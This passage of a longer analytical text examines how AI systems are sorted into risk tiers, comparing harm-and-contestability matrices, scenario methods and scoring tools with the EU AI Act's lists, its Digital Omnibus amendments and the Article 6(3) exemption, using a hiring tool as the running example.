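Anyone using the table also has to decide how many uses of a system the likelihood should cover. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, a harm that is improbable in any single use may be almost certain over a year. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because it misreads a CV, and that these errors are independent. Each applicant has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly rejected in this way. The chance that it happens to at least one of the 300 applicants for a post is about 26%, and over ten such posts it is about 95%. If a wrongful rejection counts as a serious harm, the same tool is rated minimal-risk for an applicant, high-risk for a vacancy and unacceptable over ten vacancies.

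Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when providers and deployers pick the interpretation that suits them. An employer could keep its estimate at zero by never following up the people it rejects, because it would then record no wrongful rejections. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under more than one interpretation, which would at least show a regulator how much the estimate depends on the interpretation.

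### Scenarios instead of categories

In Novelli and colleagues' approach, the table comes after a longer analysis, whose structure they borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. An assessor describes a specific use of the system, then examines four things: the hazard, what is exposed to it, how vulnerable the affected people are, and what existing measures reduce the risk. For the hiring tool, the hazard might be a model trained on past decisions that favoured men. Equal treatment and the applicants' livelihoods are exposed to it. Applicants are more vulnerable if they have few other employers to turn to, and a proper review of rejections would count as an existing measure.

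The four factors interact, and a list of high-risk uses cannot account for that. Novelli and colleagues' main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Poor training data is more dangerous when the model is also opaque, because judges and lawyers are less likely to notice the bias. The danger increases further if they know little about data and rely too heavily on the result. So the same software could belong in different tiers in different courts.

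Contestability clearly fits into this method, since a working appeal reduces the risk that remains. But its absence could be counted twice. Novelli and colleagues treat a lack of control bodies and procedures as a source of vulnerability, so an assessor might penalize a system once for that vulnerability and again for having no existing measure to reduce the risk.

They then test whether the resulting tier is proportionate, with a formula adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

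*W* = (*I* × *Wx*) / (*C* × *Wy*)

Here *I* is how strongly the tier's rules interfere with a value the system serves, such as public safety, and *C* is how important it is in this case to satisfy a competing value, such as privacy. *Wx* and *Wy* are the weights of the two values in the abstract. Each number is 1, 2, 4 or 16. If the result is between 1 and 4, the tier stands. Otherwise, the assessor should reconsider it.

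For the reoffending software, Novelli and colleagues set *I* to 16 and the other three numbers to 4, which gives (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, just inside the range. If the competing principle, criminal culpability, had an abstract weight of only 2, the result would be 8 and the tier would need revising. But the scale jumps from 4 to 16. If it had kept doubling, the top value would have been 8, the two results would have been 2 and 4, and the tier would not have needed revising in either case. The formula has the same weakness as the multiplied matrix. They say they use the numbers for clarity and that the comparison could be made without them.

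Scenario analysis also takes a lot of work. Novelli and colleagues accept that it could deter companies from using AI in the short run, and they propose that the EU specify the main risk factors for each field in advance. That would save effort and leave assessors less room for arbitrary choices, but it would bring back some of the rigidity the method was meant to remove.

### Grading harm to fundamental rights

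All these methods require a judgement about how severe the harm is. Gasiola and colleagues explain why this is difficult for fundamental rights. A breach of privacy may leave no visible damage, people value the same loss differently, and a widely used system can have too many effects to trace. Money is a poor common unit. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country, but there is no standard amount for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that assessors can still rank interferences with rights by seriousness. That seems right, but a ranking is all they will get, and ranks can't be meaningfully multiplied.

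The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published non-binding guidance on assessing AI systems. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into three components. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Reversibility is how far they can be restored to their previous situation. Assessors consider these together with probability, for each possible harm and each group affected.

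The same mistake can be easier to reverse for some people than for others. An applicant with savings and two other interviews may recover from a wrongful rejection in a week, while one who needed the job to keep her flat may not recover for years. Assessors using HUDERIA are supposed to take such differences into account, but a single level of reversibility for the whole tool would hide them.

HUDERIA counts reversibility as part of severity, whereas Germany's Data Ethics Commission counted it under likelihood. This choice can change the risk rating. In Novelli and colleagues' table, a moderate harm with a likelihood of 60% to 80% is high-risk. Raising its severity one level because it is irreversible makes the risk unacceptable, but raising its likelihood one band instead leaves it high-risk.

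The Council of Europe lets national authorities or project teams choose how to combine the components, whether by a matrix, a calculation or written rules. Contestability is not one of the components, and teams consider access to remedies later, when they plan how to reduce the harms they have found. A promised appeals procedure therefore should not lower the first estimate of severity, although teams may still take it into account when they judge whether a harm is reversible.

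*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. In the version adopted in 2024, these are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring software or tools that price life and health insurance. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Article 27 gives them no scale for scoring any of this. A city council using a high-risk tool to rank 300 job applications would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

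Organisations are still working out how to carry out such assessments. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), eight of 16 privacy professionals interviewed described combining such assessments with the data protection assessments they already do. Of five who had experience with a fundamental rights assessment, two named the method they used and three did not. Another participant worried about "invading some other team's scope". If two councils assessed the same hiring tool in these conditions, their reports would probably not be easy to compare.

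*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) offers a decision tree for a related EU law on very large online platforms and search engines. It assesses the degree of interference with a right separately from the psychological, financial or other damage that people suffer, and considers whether each can be reversed. This separation is useful for hiring, because an employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has interfered seriously with her right to equal treatment even if she finds a better job the next day.

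The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* does produce a single number. It contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of points scored determines which of four levels a system is assigned. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a version from April 2023, describes these levels partly by reversibility, from effects that are "reversible and brief" at Level I to ones that are "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. However, reversibility is only one of many inputs to the score. The whole section on impact is worth 52 points, or 31% of the total, so a system that got all of those points and no others would be at Level II.

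Officials who don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score, which rewards ignorance. The tool also deducts 15% if a project earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, which include procedures for challenging a decision. The deduction would move a system with 90 points from Level III to Level II. In the 2023 version of the directive, a human had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

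### Do different assessors give the same answer?

Small disagreements between assessors can change the score substantially. The hiring tool scored 12, with harm at 3 and dependence at 4. Rating both one level lower gives 6, and rating both one level higher gives 20.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts checked the output of software that proposes an AI Act tier from a system's documentation. All five agreed that a hiring tool was high-risk. Hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so they hardly needed to weigh any harm. Three classed a segmentation tool as high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell. That decision depended on a rule about biometric categorisation, and two experts commented that the documents did not contain enough information to support applying the rule.

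People without legal training find the categories harder. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. Several of the 11 they observed misread the questions about prohibited practices because they considered possible misuse of the system rather than its intended use. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Participants classified systems from their own work, so the results cannot show how often two people would agree about the same system.

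Agreement is much better on narrow technical questions with a fixed scoring guide. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated security threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents by answering set questions. The researchers calculated a severity band from the answers, and 111 of 120 ratings led to the same band as the original assessment. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical in 18 of 30 cases and within one level in 29, but a difference of one level can change the tier.

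Those two assessors tended to disagree when a document described a safeguard but there was no evidence that anyone enforced it. Assessors are likely to disagree about redress for the same reason. An employer's privacy notice may promise that a person will review any rejection on request. One assessor might accept this as a remedy, while another might want to see how many reviews took place and whether any led to an interview.

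Even experienced raters can disagree when the question is about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers to people with mental health problems. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error, and the experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. They held different views of what AI should do in this field, so clearer instructions might not have helped much. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) found little consensus about how severe many clauses in privacy policies were, partly because participants cared about privacy to different degrees.

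None of these studies asked people to score both harm and contestability. Together they suggest that assessors could agree fairly well on facts such as whether an appeal exists and how long it takes, if they have the evidence. They would probably agree less on how bad it is to lose an interview through a biased ranking. Averaging their scores would produce a stable number but hide a disagreement about values that somebody ought to settle openly.

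### Aids to judgement or thresholds?

Krafft and colleagues and Germany's Network AI in Employment and Social Protection Services offer their matrices as aids to judgement, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Krafft and colleagues did not intend sharp boundaries between their classes, and the Network left its checklist without numbered classes. A project team that works through a matrix has to consider whether people can appeal, which it might otherwise have forgotten, and colleagues who disagree about the result can see on which axis they differ. Cox's findings do little to undermine this use, because nobody is relying on the exact cell.

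The reply is weaker once a class carries legal duties. Krafft and colleagues' proposal requires traceable decisions from Class 3 systems but not from Class 2 systems. A company that sells a hiring tool near the boundary has to know the tool's class before building it, and has a strong incentive to argue for Class 2. A regulator can use judgement in drawing the line, but must still put the tool in one class or the other.

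Regulators could still avoid some of these problems by publishing the harm and contestability levels separately, with the reasons for each, and checking whether the tier changes under a different set of labels or when either level moves by one. If the tier stays the same, the scoring method hardly matters. If it changes, as with the fraud tool and the hiring tool, an official should have to explain in words why one deserves stricter rules than the other.

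## How does the EU AI Act assign a system to a tier?

To place a system in a tier, a provider must check whether it is on the EU AI Act's lists of banned practices, regulated products and sensitive uses. The provider doesn't have to calculate a score, because lawmakers did most of the weighing of harm when they wrote the lists. The four tiers are prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and minimal risk, where the Act requires almost nothing.

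### AI systems and banned practices

The Act applies only to AI systems. It defines these as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Whether a system meets this definition depends largely on whether it infers. A ranking model that learned from past hiring decisions meets it. A points table that gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience probably doesn't, because a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote.

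The boundary is blurred, though. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and lists technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. One group of codes covers "symbolic AI and expert systems", many of which also run on rules that people wrote. The Polish job centres' profiling tool used fixed scoring rules, so it might fall outside the Act. The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid would have included it, because the pyramid is not limited to AI.

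If the software is an AI system, the provider next checks whether the Act bans it. The European Commission's overview lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

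The Act does not ban ranking CVs. But if the provider added a feature that judged candidates' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans treat recruitment as part of the workplace. An excellent appeals procedure would not affect whether the ban applied. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's matrix, by contrast, a developer can move a system out of the forbidden class by improving redress.

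Safeguards do matter for the newest ban. A provider breaks it by marketing a system for making such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of an ordinary image generator can therefore avoid the ban by adding reasonable safeguards, but a hiring tool stays in the high-risk tier however good its safeguards are.

### Products and their safety components

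An AI system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, in Article 6(1), covers systems that are products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. The safety law must also require a third party to assess the product. Software that checks scans for breast cancer would normally enter the tier this way, as a medical device.

The European Parliament and Council narrowed this route in 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count. In a lift, a program that detects a person in the doorway is a safety component. A program that shortens waiting times is one only if a fault in it could hurt somebody.

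They also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, objects that machinery law covers product safety and was not designed to address bias, surveillance or workers' ability to challenge decisions. The amendment requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can judge whether the Commission has provided it until it writes the new requirements.

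The hiring tool is not part of any such product, so its provider moves on to the second route.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, and a system in one of those areas qualifies only if its particular use is listed. Most of the gaps in the table's last column come from the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the lists.

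| Area | Examples of uses on the list | Not, or not clearly, on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water and energy supply | Other software that keeps a network running |
| Education and training | Admissions, marking, spotting cheating in exams | Most tools for independent learning |
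| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring of workers | No gap flagged in the review |
| Essential services and benefits | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance | Tenant screening, motor insurance |
| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, estimating who may become a victim of crime | Cameras that detect traffic offences |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications | Checking travel documents |
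| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote | Many political deepfakes |

The employment entry includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". This describes the hiring tool, so it is high-risk unless the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk applies. The tier is the same whether a supermarket uses the tool to fill 1,000 jobs or a law firm uses it to fill one, and whether or not rejected applicants can ask a second recruiter to look at their applications.

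A system's tier therefore depends heavily on how its provider describes it. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks documents of any kind by how well they match a description, and an employer starts using it on CVs. Because the employer has changed the program's purpose to a high-risk one, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company has to help by sharing documentation and known limitations, but the Act exempts companies that clearly state that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. A sentence to that effect in the product's terms could leave the employer without the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

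### What each tier requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply in addition to any others. People have to be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, providers have to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and deployers have to disclose deepfakes. Ranking CVs triggers none of these duties, but if a chatbot interviewed the top 30 applicants, they would have to be able to tell that it was a chatbot.

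The high-risk tier is much more demanding. The provider of the hiring tool has to manage risks throughout the tool's life, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It has to make the tool suitably accurate and secure, design it so that people can oversee it, and give the employer usable instructions. It must also have a quality management system, register the tool in an EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

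The employer has to follow the instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs. It also has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Otherwise, the 270 applicants ranked below the top 30 might never find out. But none of these duties requires the employer to reconsider a rejection.

Among the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an independent body before sale. The company that makes the hiring tool assesses its own compliance, whereas at Level 3 of the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid an authority might have to approve the tool first.

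### Flats and therapy chatbots

Suppose a letting agency receives 300 applications for one flat and ranks them with software much like the employer's. The applicants don't see the ranking, and the 270 at the bottom get a standard rejection. Respondents to a consultation told the European Commission that Annex III does not clearly cover tenant screening. Its entry on creditworthiness should apply if the software calculates a credit score, but the agency may have no high-risk duties if the software instead predicts who will be a quiet and tidy tenant.

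This difference is hard to justify by harm or contestability. Losing a home can be as serious as losing a job interview, and rejected tenants are no better able than job applicants to challenge the result or avoid the software. The two tools would be close together on the German matrices.

A therapy chatbot's tier can depend on how its provider markets it. According to the European Commission, a chatbot that treats a specific mental health condition may be a medical device, which can bring it into the high-risk tier through Annex I. One that recognises emotions is high-risk under Annex III. One that manipulates vulnerable users and causes significant harm may be illegal. Most chatbots that providers market as wellbeing tools fit none of these categories and have only transparency duties. The Commission decided to monitor them and collect more evidence before proposing any change.

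Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers this the most revealing part of the review and writes that such chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe. He describes them as entirely outside the high-risk tier, which slightly overstates a real gap because there are exceptions. Adding contestability to the assessment might not close the gap, because a chatbot that gives a suicidal person bad advice has not made a decision that anyone could appeal. An assessor using the AI Ethics Impact Group's matrix might also rate dependence as low because users can in principle switch chatbots at any time, although a lonely user who talks to one every night may find it very hard to stop.

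### Why lawmakers chose a list

The Commission first proposed something closer to a case-by-case test in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. An application would be high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would normally not meet the second condition. The White Paper mentioned the Data Ethics Commission's five levels but proposed only a division between high-risk applications and the rest.

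If a system must meet both tests to count as high-risk, a dangerous use in a supposedly safe sector would not qualify. The White Paper dealt with this by making exceptions, including one for recruitment. AI in hiring would always be high-risk, whatever the employer's sector, because hiring is important for equal treatment.

In April 2021 the Commission replaced the sectors and the two tests with a list of uses. Its impact assessment had also considered voluntary labels, separate rules for each sector, and compulsory requirements for all AI. In the 2021 proposal every system on the list was high-risk. The Council and the Parliament later added the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, so the final law combines a closed list with a limited case-by-case test.

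The main argument for a list is that it's predictable. A company can find out before it builds a hiring tool that the tool will be high-risk, and it can't get a lower tier by choosing a convenient estimate of how likely harm is. The five experts' agreement about a hiring tool, described earlier, suggests that a list is also easier for assessors to apply.

Critics such as Novelli and colleagues reply that a list ignores the context in which people use a system. In November 2021, more than 100 civil society organisations, including EDRi, complained that the proposal sorted systems into fixed categories in advance. They wanted lawmakers to be able to update all the lists, including the list of banned practices. Many companies worried instead that a harmless tool would be subject to heavy duties merely because somebody used it in a sensitive field.

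By 2025 there was little pressure to abandon the list. The European Commission received 547 responses to its consultation. About 20% of respondents suggested new uses, extensions or new areas, and most did not support removing anything. However, the Commission counted blank answers as satisfaction with the list, so the consultation is weak evidence that the other 80% approved of it.

### How the list can change

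Contestability has a place in the Act after all, in the rules for updating Annex III. Under Article 7 the Commission can add a use within the eight areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. The factors it has to consider include:

- whether people depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out
- whether there is an imbalance of power between them and the deployer
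- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- whether EU law already gives people effective redress, not counting claims for damages.

These factors resemble the German idea of dependence on the decision, but they apply to a whole type of use. The Commission could consider tenants' weak position when deciding whether to list tenant screening, but it could not put one letting agency in a lower tier for having a good complaints procedure. Article 7 also limits how far reversibility can count in a system's favour, because an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A discriminatory job rejection, for example, would not count as easily reversible even if the employer corrected it quickly.

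The first review hardly used these factors. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that it missed its August 2025 deadline. In the review, published in May 2026, the European Commission proposed no change to Annex III. It discussed the gaps mainly in terms of recorded harm and other EU laws, and said little about whether people could opt out or have a result corrected. The Commission also thought a fuller evaluation would have to wait for practical experience with the high-risk rules, which had not started to apply.

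Much of the evidence came from an OECD database of AI incidents, which relies mostly on media coverage and so is poor at capturing harm that victims don't notice. Dangerous advice from a chatbot can make the news, but a tenant who doesn't know that software ranked her can't tell a journalist about it. Evidence for adding a system to the list may therefore be scarcest when its decisions are hard to contest.

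Only the Parliament and the Council, not the Commission, can add a ninth area, and they must amend the law to do it. The Commission's first review of the areas themselves is not due until August 2028. Lawmakers can move faster, as they did with the ban on intimate deepfakes. EDRi accepts that the ban purports to address real harms, but complains that lawmakers rushed it through the Omnibus instead of using the Act's own review procedure.

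### How many systems are high-risk?

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It made this forecast before the law existed, and nobody had a full inventory of AI applications to check it against.

appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried classifying real examples. In a study from 2023 it examined 106 AI systems used in companies and found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. It could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Employment was one of the fields with many unclear cases. The study used drafts of the Act, and its sample did not represent all AI in Europe, so it is best read as a sign of how unclear the drafts were.

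In its 2026 review, the European Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and looked more closely at about 30% of them. Around a third of those, or one in ten of the total, probably belonged to an Annex III area. The Commission did not produce a new estimate. The one-in-ten figure is a share of reported incidents worldwide, and a single widely used system can cause many incidents while thousands of others cause none. The EU database may allow a better count once providers of high-risk systems have to register.

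### The draft guidelines

The European Commission has also drafted guidelines that could settle many of the unclear cases. They were due in February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May and gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk under each annex.

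A public consultation on the European Commission's draft guidelines ran until 23 July. The Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes formal adoption as the next step. As of early December 2026, there is no clear sign that the Commission has adopted the guidelines, so they are best treated as a draft. The final version will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

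### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Their two main reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

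Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the governments' delays mattered more. Standards are voluntary, since a provider can show compliance in other ways, but the law can't work without authorities to enforce it. The head of an association of testing and certification companies said in Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several still had not finished after the Omnibus.

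The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues that the EU has postponed the Act's problems without solving them. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but she objects mostly to how the requirements are implemented, not to where the tiers' boundaries lie. She argues that one standard is meant to cover fields as different as health care and policing, that too few bodies are qualified to carry out assessments, and that the division of work between authorities is unclear. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still lack it in December 2027.

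EDRi also criticises the delay, but because people will wait longer for the protections they were promised. It would have preferred timely guidance and better-funded authorities. EDRi and Raposo disagree about how much regulation Europe needs, but both doubt that later dates will make the law clearer. Both also worry about who can cope with its complexity. Raposo is concerned about small companies with few lawyers, while The Good Lobby, a civic advocacy group, warns that the people most affected by AI may be the least able to challenge it.

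EDRi's most serious complaint concerns systems already on sale. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that one unit on the market is enough for the exemption. If the provider of the hiring tool sells a single copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but tools intended for private employers have no such deadline.

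This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make a tool fairer. Two applicants could also face equally risky tools in 2029 but have different protection because one employer bought an older product. The exemption for existing tools could last as long as employers keep using them, while the 16-month delay will end for everyone on the same day.

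## Does a human in the process lower the tier?

Under the AI Act, having a person review a system's results does little to lower its risk tier. The EU considers whether people can override a type of system when it decides which uses belong in Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. Once a use is on the list, a provider can take a particular system out of the high-risk tier only by showing that it has almost no effect on the substance of decisions. An employer might argue that its ranking tool only gives advice because a recruiter reads the top 30 applications and picks six people to interview, but the recruiter's involvement doesn't show that the tool has so little effect.

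### Human control and the list of uses

Article 7(2) lists 11 criteria that the European Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 amendments did not change them. Several criteria concern harm, such as how intense it could be and whether it has already happened. Five concern people's control over the outcome, and these largely correspond to the second axis of the German matrices.

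| Criterion in Article 7(2) | Closest factor in the German matrices |
|---|---|
| How autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override it | Control; full automation |
| Whether people depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out | Switchability; choice and switching |
| Imbalance of power or knowledge between people and the deployer | No single counterpart; overlaps with choice and with people's ability to judge the output |
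| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Redress; correctability in the labour ministry's checklist |
| Whether EU law already provides effective redress | Redress |

The override criterion covers whether people can override a decision, not how often they do. Because the Polish counsellors could change any profile, their tool would look well controlled on a literal reading, even though they changed only 0.58% of profiles. The Commission would notice the problem only by looking at the evidence of actual harm, which is a separate criterion.

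Redress also has a narrower meaning in Article 7(2) than in the dependence matrix. The article counts only redress under EU law, whereas the AI Ethics Impact Group counted any workable way of challenging a decision, including one that a company sets up itself. The narrower meaning makes sense for a rule about a whole type of use, because the Commission can't assume that every employer in Europe will choose to reread rejected applications.

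The Act doesn't weight the criteria. The Commission therefore has to trade off harm against control, as anyone who draws a matrix does, but it doesn't have to show how it did so.

The Commission changes the list through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. To remove a use, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection. Both conditions would be hard to meet through good human oversight. If recruiters became so careful that hiring tools no longer posed a significant risk, taking the tools off the list would also end the legal duty to oversee them, which could reduce protection.

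### How the exemption came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption for listed systems. The Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament both wanted one but disagreed about what the test should be and who should check it.

The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. Under that wording, an employer could have argued that a ranking was purely accessory whenever the recruiter made up her own mind. The Parliament's position of June 2023 instead treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

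More than 100 civil society organisations opposed the whole idea in September 2023 and asked lawmakers to return to the Commission's original approach, because providers would otherwise have a large say in whether the strictest rules applied to them.

In the compromise, Article 6(3) opens with a version of the Parliament's test, significant risk of harm, and then sets out four conditions that, like the Council's test, concern a system's role in a decision. The compromise also reduced the Parliament's advance notice to an authority to a database entry, so a provider can start selling an exempted system without waiting for anyone to agree that it is exempt.

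### The four conditions

A listed system qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of the four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Converting visa documents into text, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
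| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Checking a human decision and producing a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones for quality control | Looking for inconsistent hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
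| It performs a preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines that bear on a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide a particular case |

A procedural task can occur in the middle of an assessment, provided the software makes no judgement about what deserves attention. The Commission's example is software that detects incomplete forms and sends them back to the applicant. The German labour ministry's checklist rated such software from low to very high dependence, depending on whether it warned people about a missing document or rejected them. The Commission's example covers only the milder case, in which the applicant gets another chance.

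A preparatory task has to come before the assessment and supply only general input. An official who receives the relevant provisions from software still has to work out how they apply to the claimant. If the software also suggests that the claimant fails to meet one of them, it has evaluated the case and this exemption doesn't apply.

The condition about improving human work applies only if a person has already finished the activity and reached a result. The Commission stresses that lawmakers wrote "improve", not "review". The software may make a decision clearer or check its reasoning, but it must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position, even in their favour. For example, a tool that found wrongly refused benefit claims and replaced each refusal with an approval would not qualify.

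Such a tool might qualify under the condition about patterns if it instead flagged a refusal as out of line with similar cases, explained the discrepancy and left an official to look again. The Commission requires this second look to be "meaningful and comprehensive", so the official must consider both the software's result and the material behind the original decision. The condition about patterns is the only one of the four that mentions human review. Under it, a person's work can help to keep a system out of the high-risk tier, but the person has to complete an assessment before the software runs. In the hiring example, the software runs first and its ranking determines which applications the recruiter reads.

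### How much influence is too much?

All four conditions are meant to identify systems that do not "materially influence" a decision. Recital 53 of the Act defines such systems as having no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

The European Commission doesn't want providers to estimate the risk separately. If a system meets one of the conditions, the provider may treat the risk as insignificant even though some risk remains. If it meets none, the provider can't argue that the system is harmless for another reason. In the recital's slightly looser wording, systems without material influence "could include" those that meet the conditions. But Article 6 lets the Commission add conditions, which it would hardly need to do if providers could invent their own.

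The severity of harm therefore does not separately affect the exemption. Software that files documents can qualify whether the documents concern asylum claims or summer jobs, although a misfiled document could do far more damage to an asylum seeker. Lawmakers considered severity when they put uses on the list, and the exemption depends on how close the software comes to the decision. The Data Ethics Commission's three degrees of software involvement also measure this closeness, but much less involvement is enough to rule out the exemption. Even a system behind an algorithm-based decision, the lowest degree, could be high-risk under the AI Act.

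It is less clear exactly how much influence a system can have before it loses the exemption. For a preparatory task, the possible impact has to be "very low". Elsewhere in the draft guidelines, a system evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the process, and a recommendation fails to count as preparatory because it plays a "decisive role". Many systems could fall between very low and decisive. For example, a program might put every language that an applicant speaks in bold type. It doesn't judge her, but it draws the recruiter's attention to some facts and away from others. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exemption narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. That helps with close cases, but it doesn't settle when formatting such as bold type counts as influence.

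A provider also can't avoid the tier by splitting a product into harmless parts. If one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results, the Commission assesses the combination as a single system. It treats systems made of several agents the same way.

### The bar on profiling

For hiring tools, the last sentence of Article 6(3) matters more than the four conditions, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. A tool that predicts how well applicants would do a job clearly does this.

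A system can use personal data without profiling anyone. Grouping people by age or height need not be profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them. The European Commission also gives the example of customs software that uses information about companies to estimate whether a consignment breaks the rules. This isn't profiling because the software assesses the goods, not a person.

Profiling makes a system high-risk even when the people profiled are not the ones the decisions are about. In the table's example of inconsistent hiring decisions, the software evaluates the recruiters. The Commission accepts that this software could meet the condition about patterns, but it is still high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. An audit of anonymised past hiring decisions can qualify for the exemption because it evaluates no identifiable recruiter or applicant.

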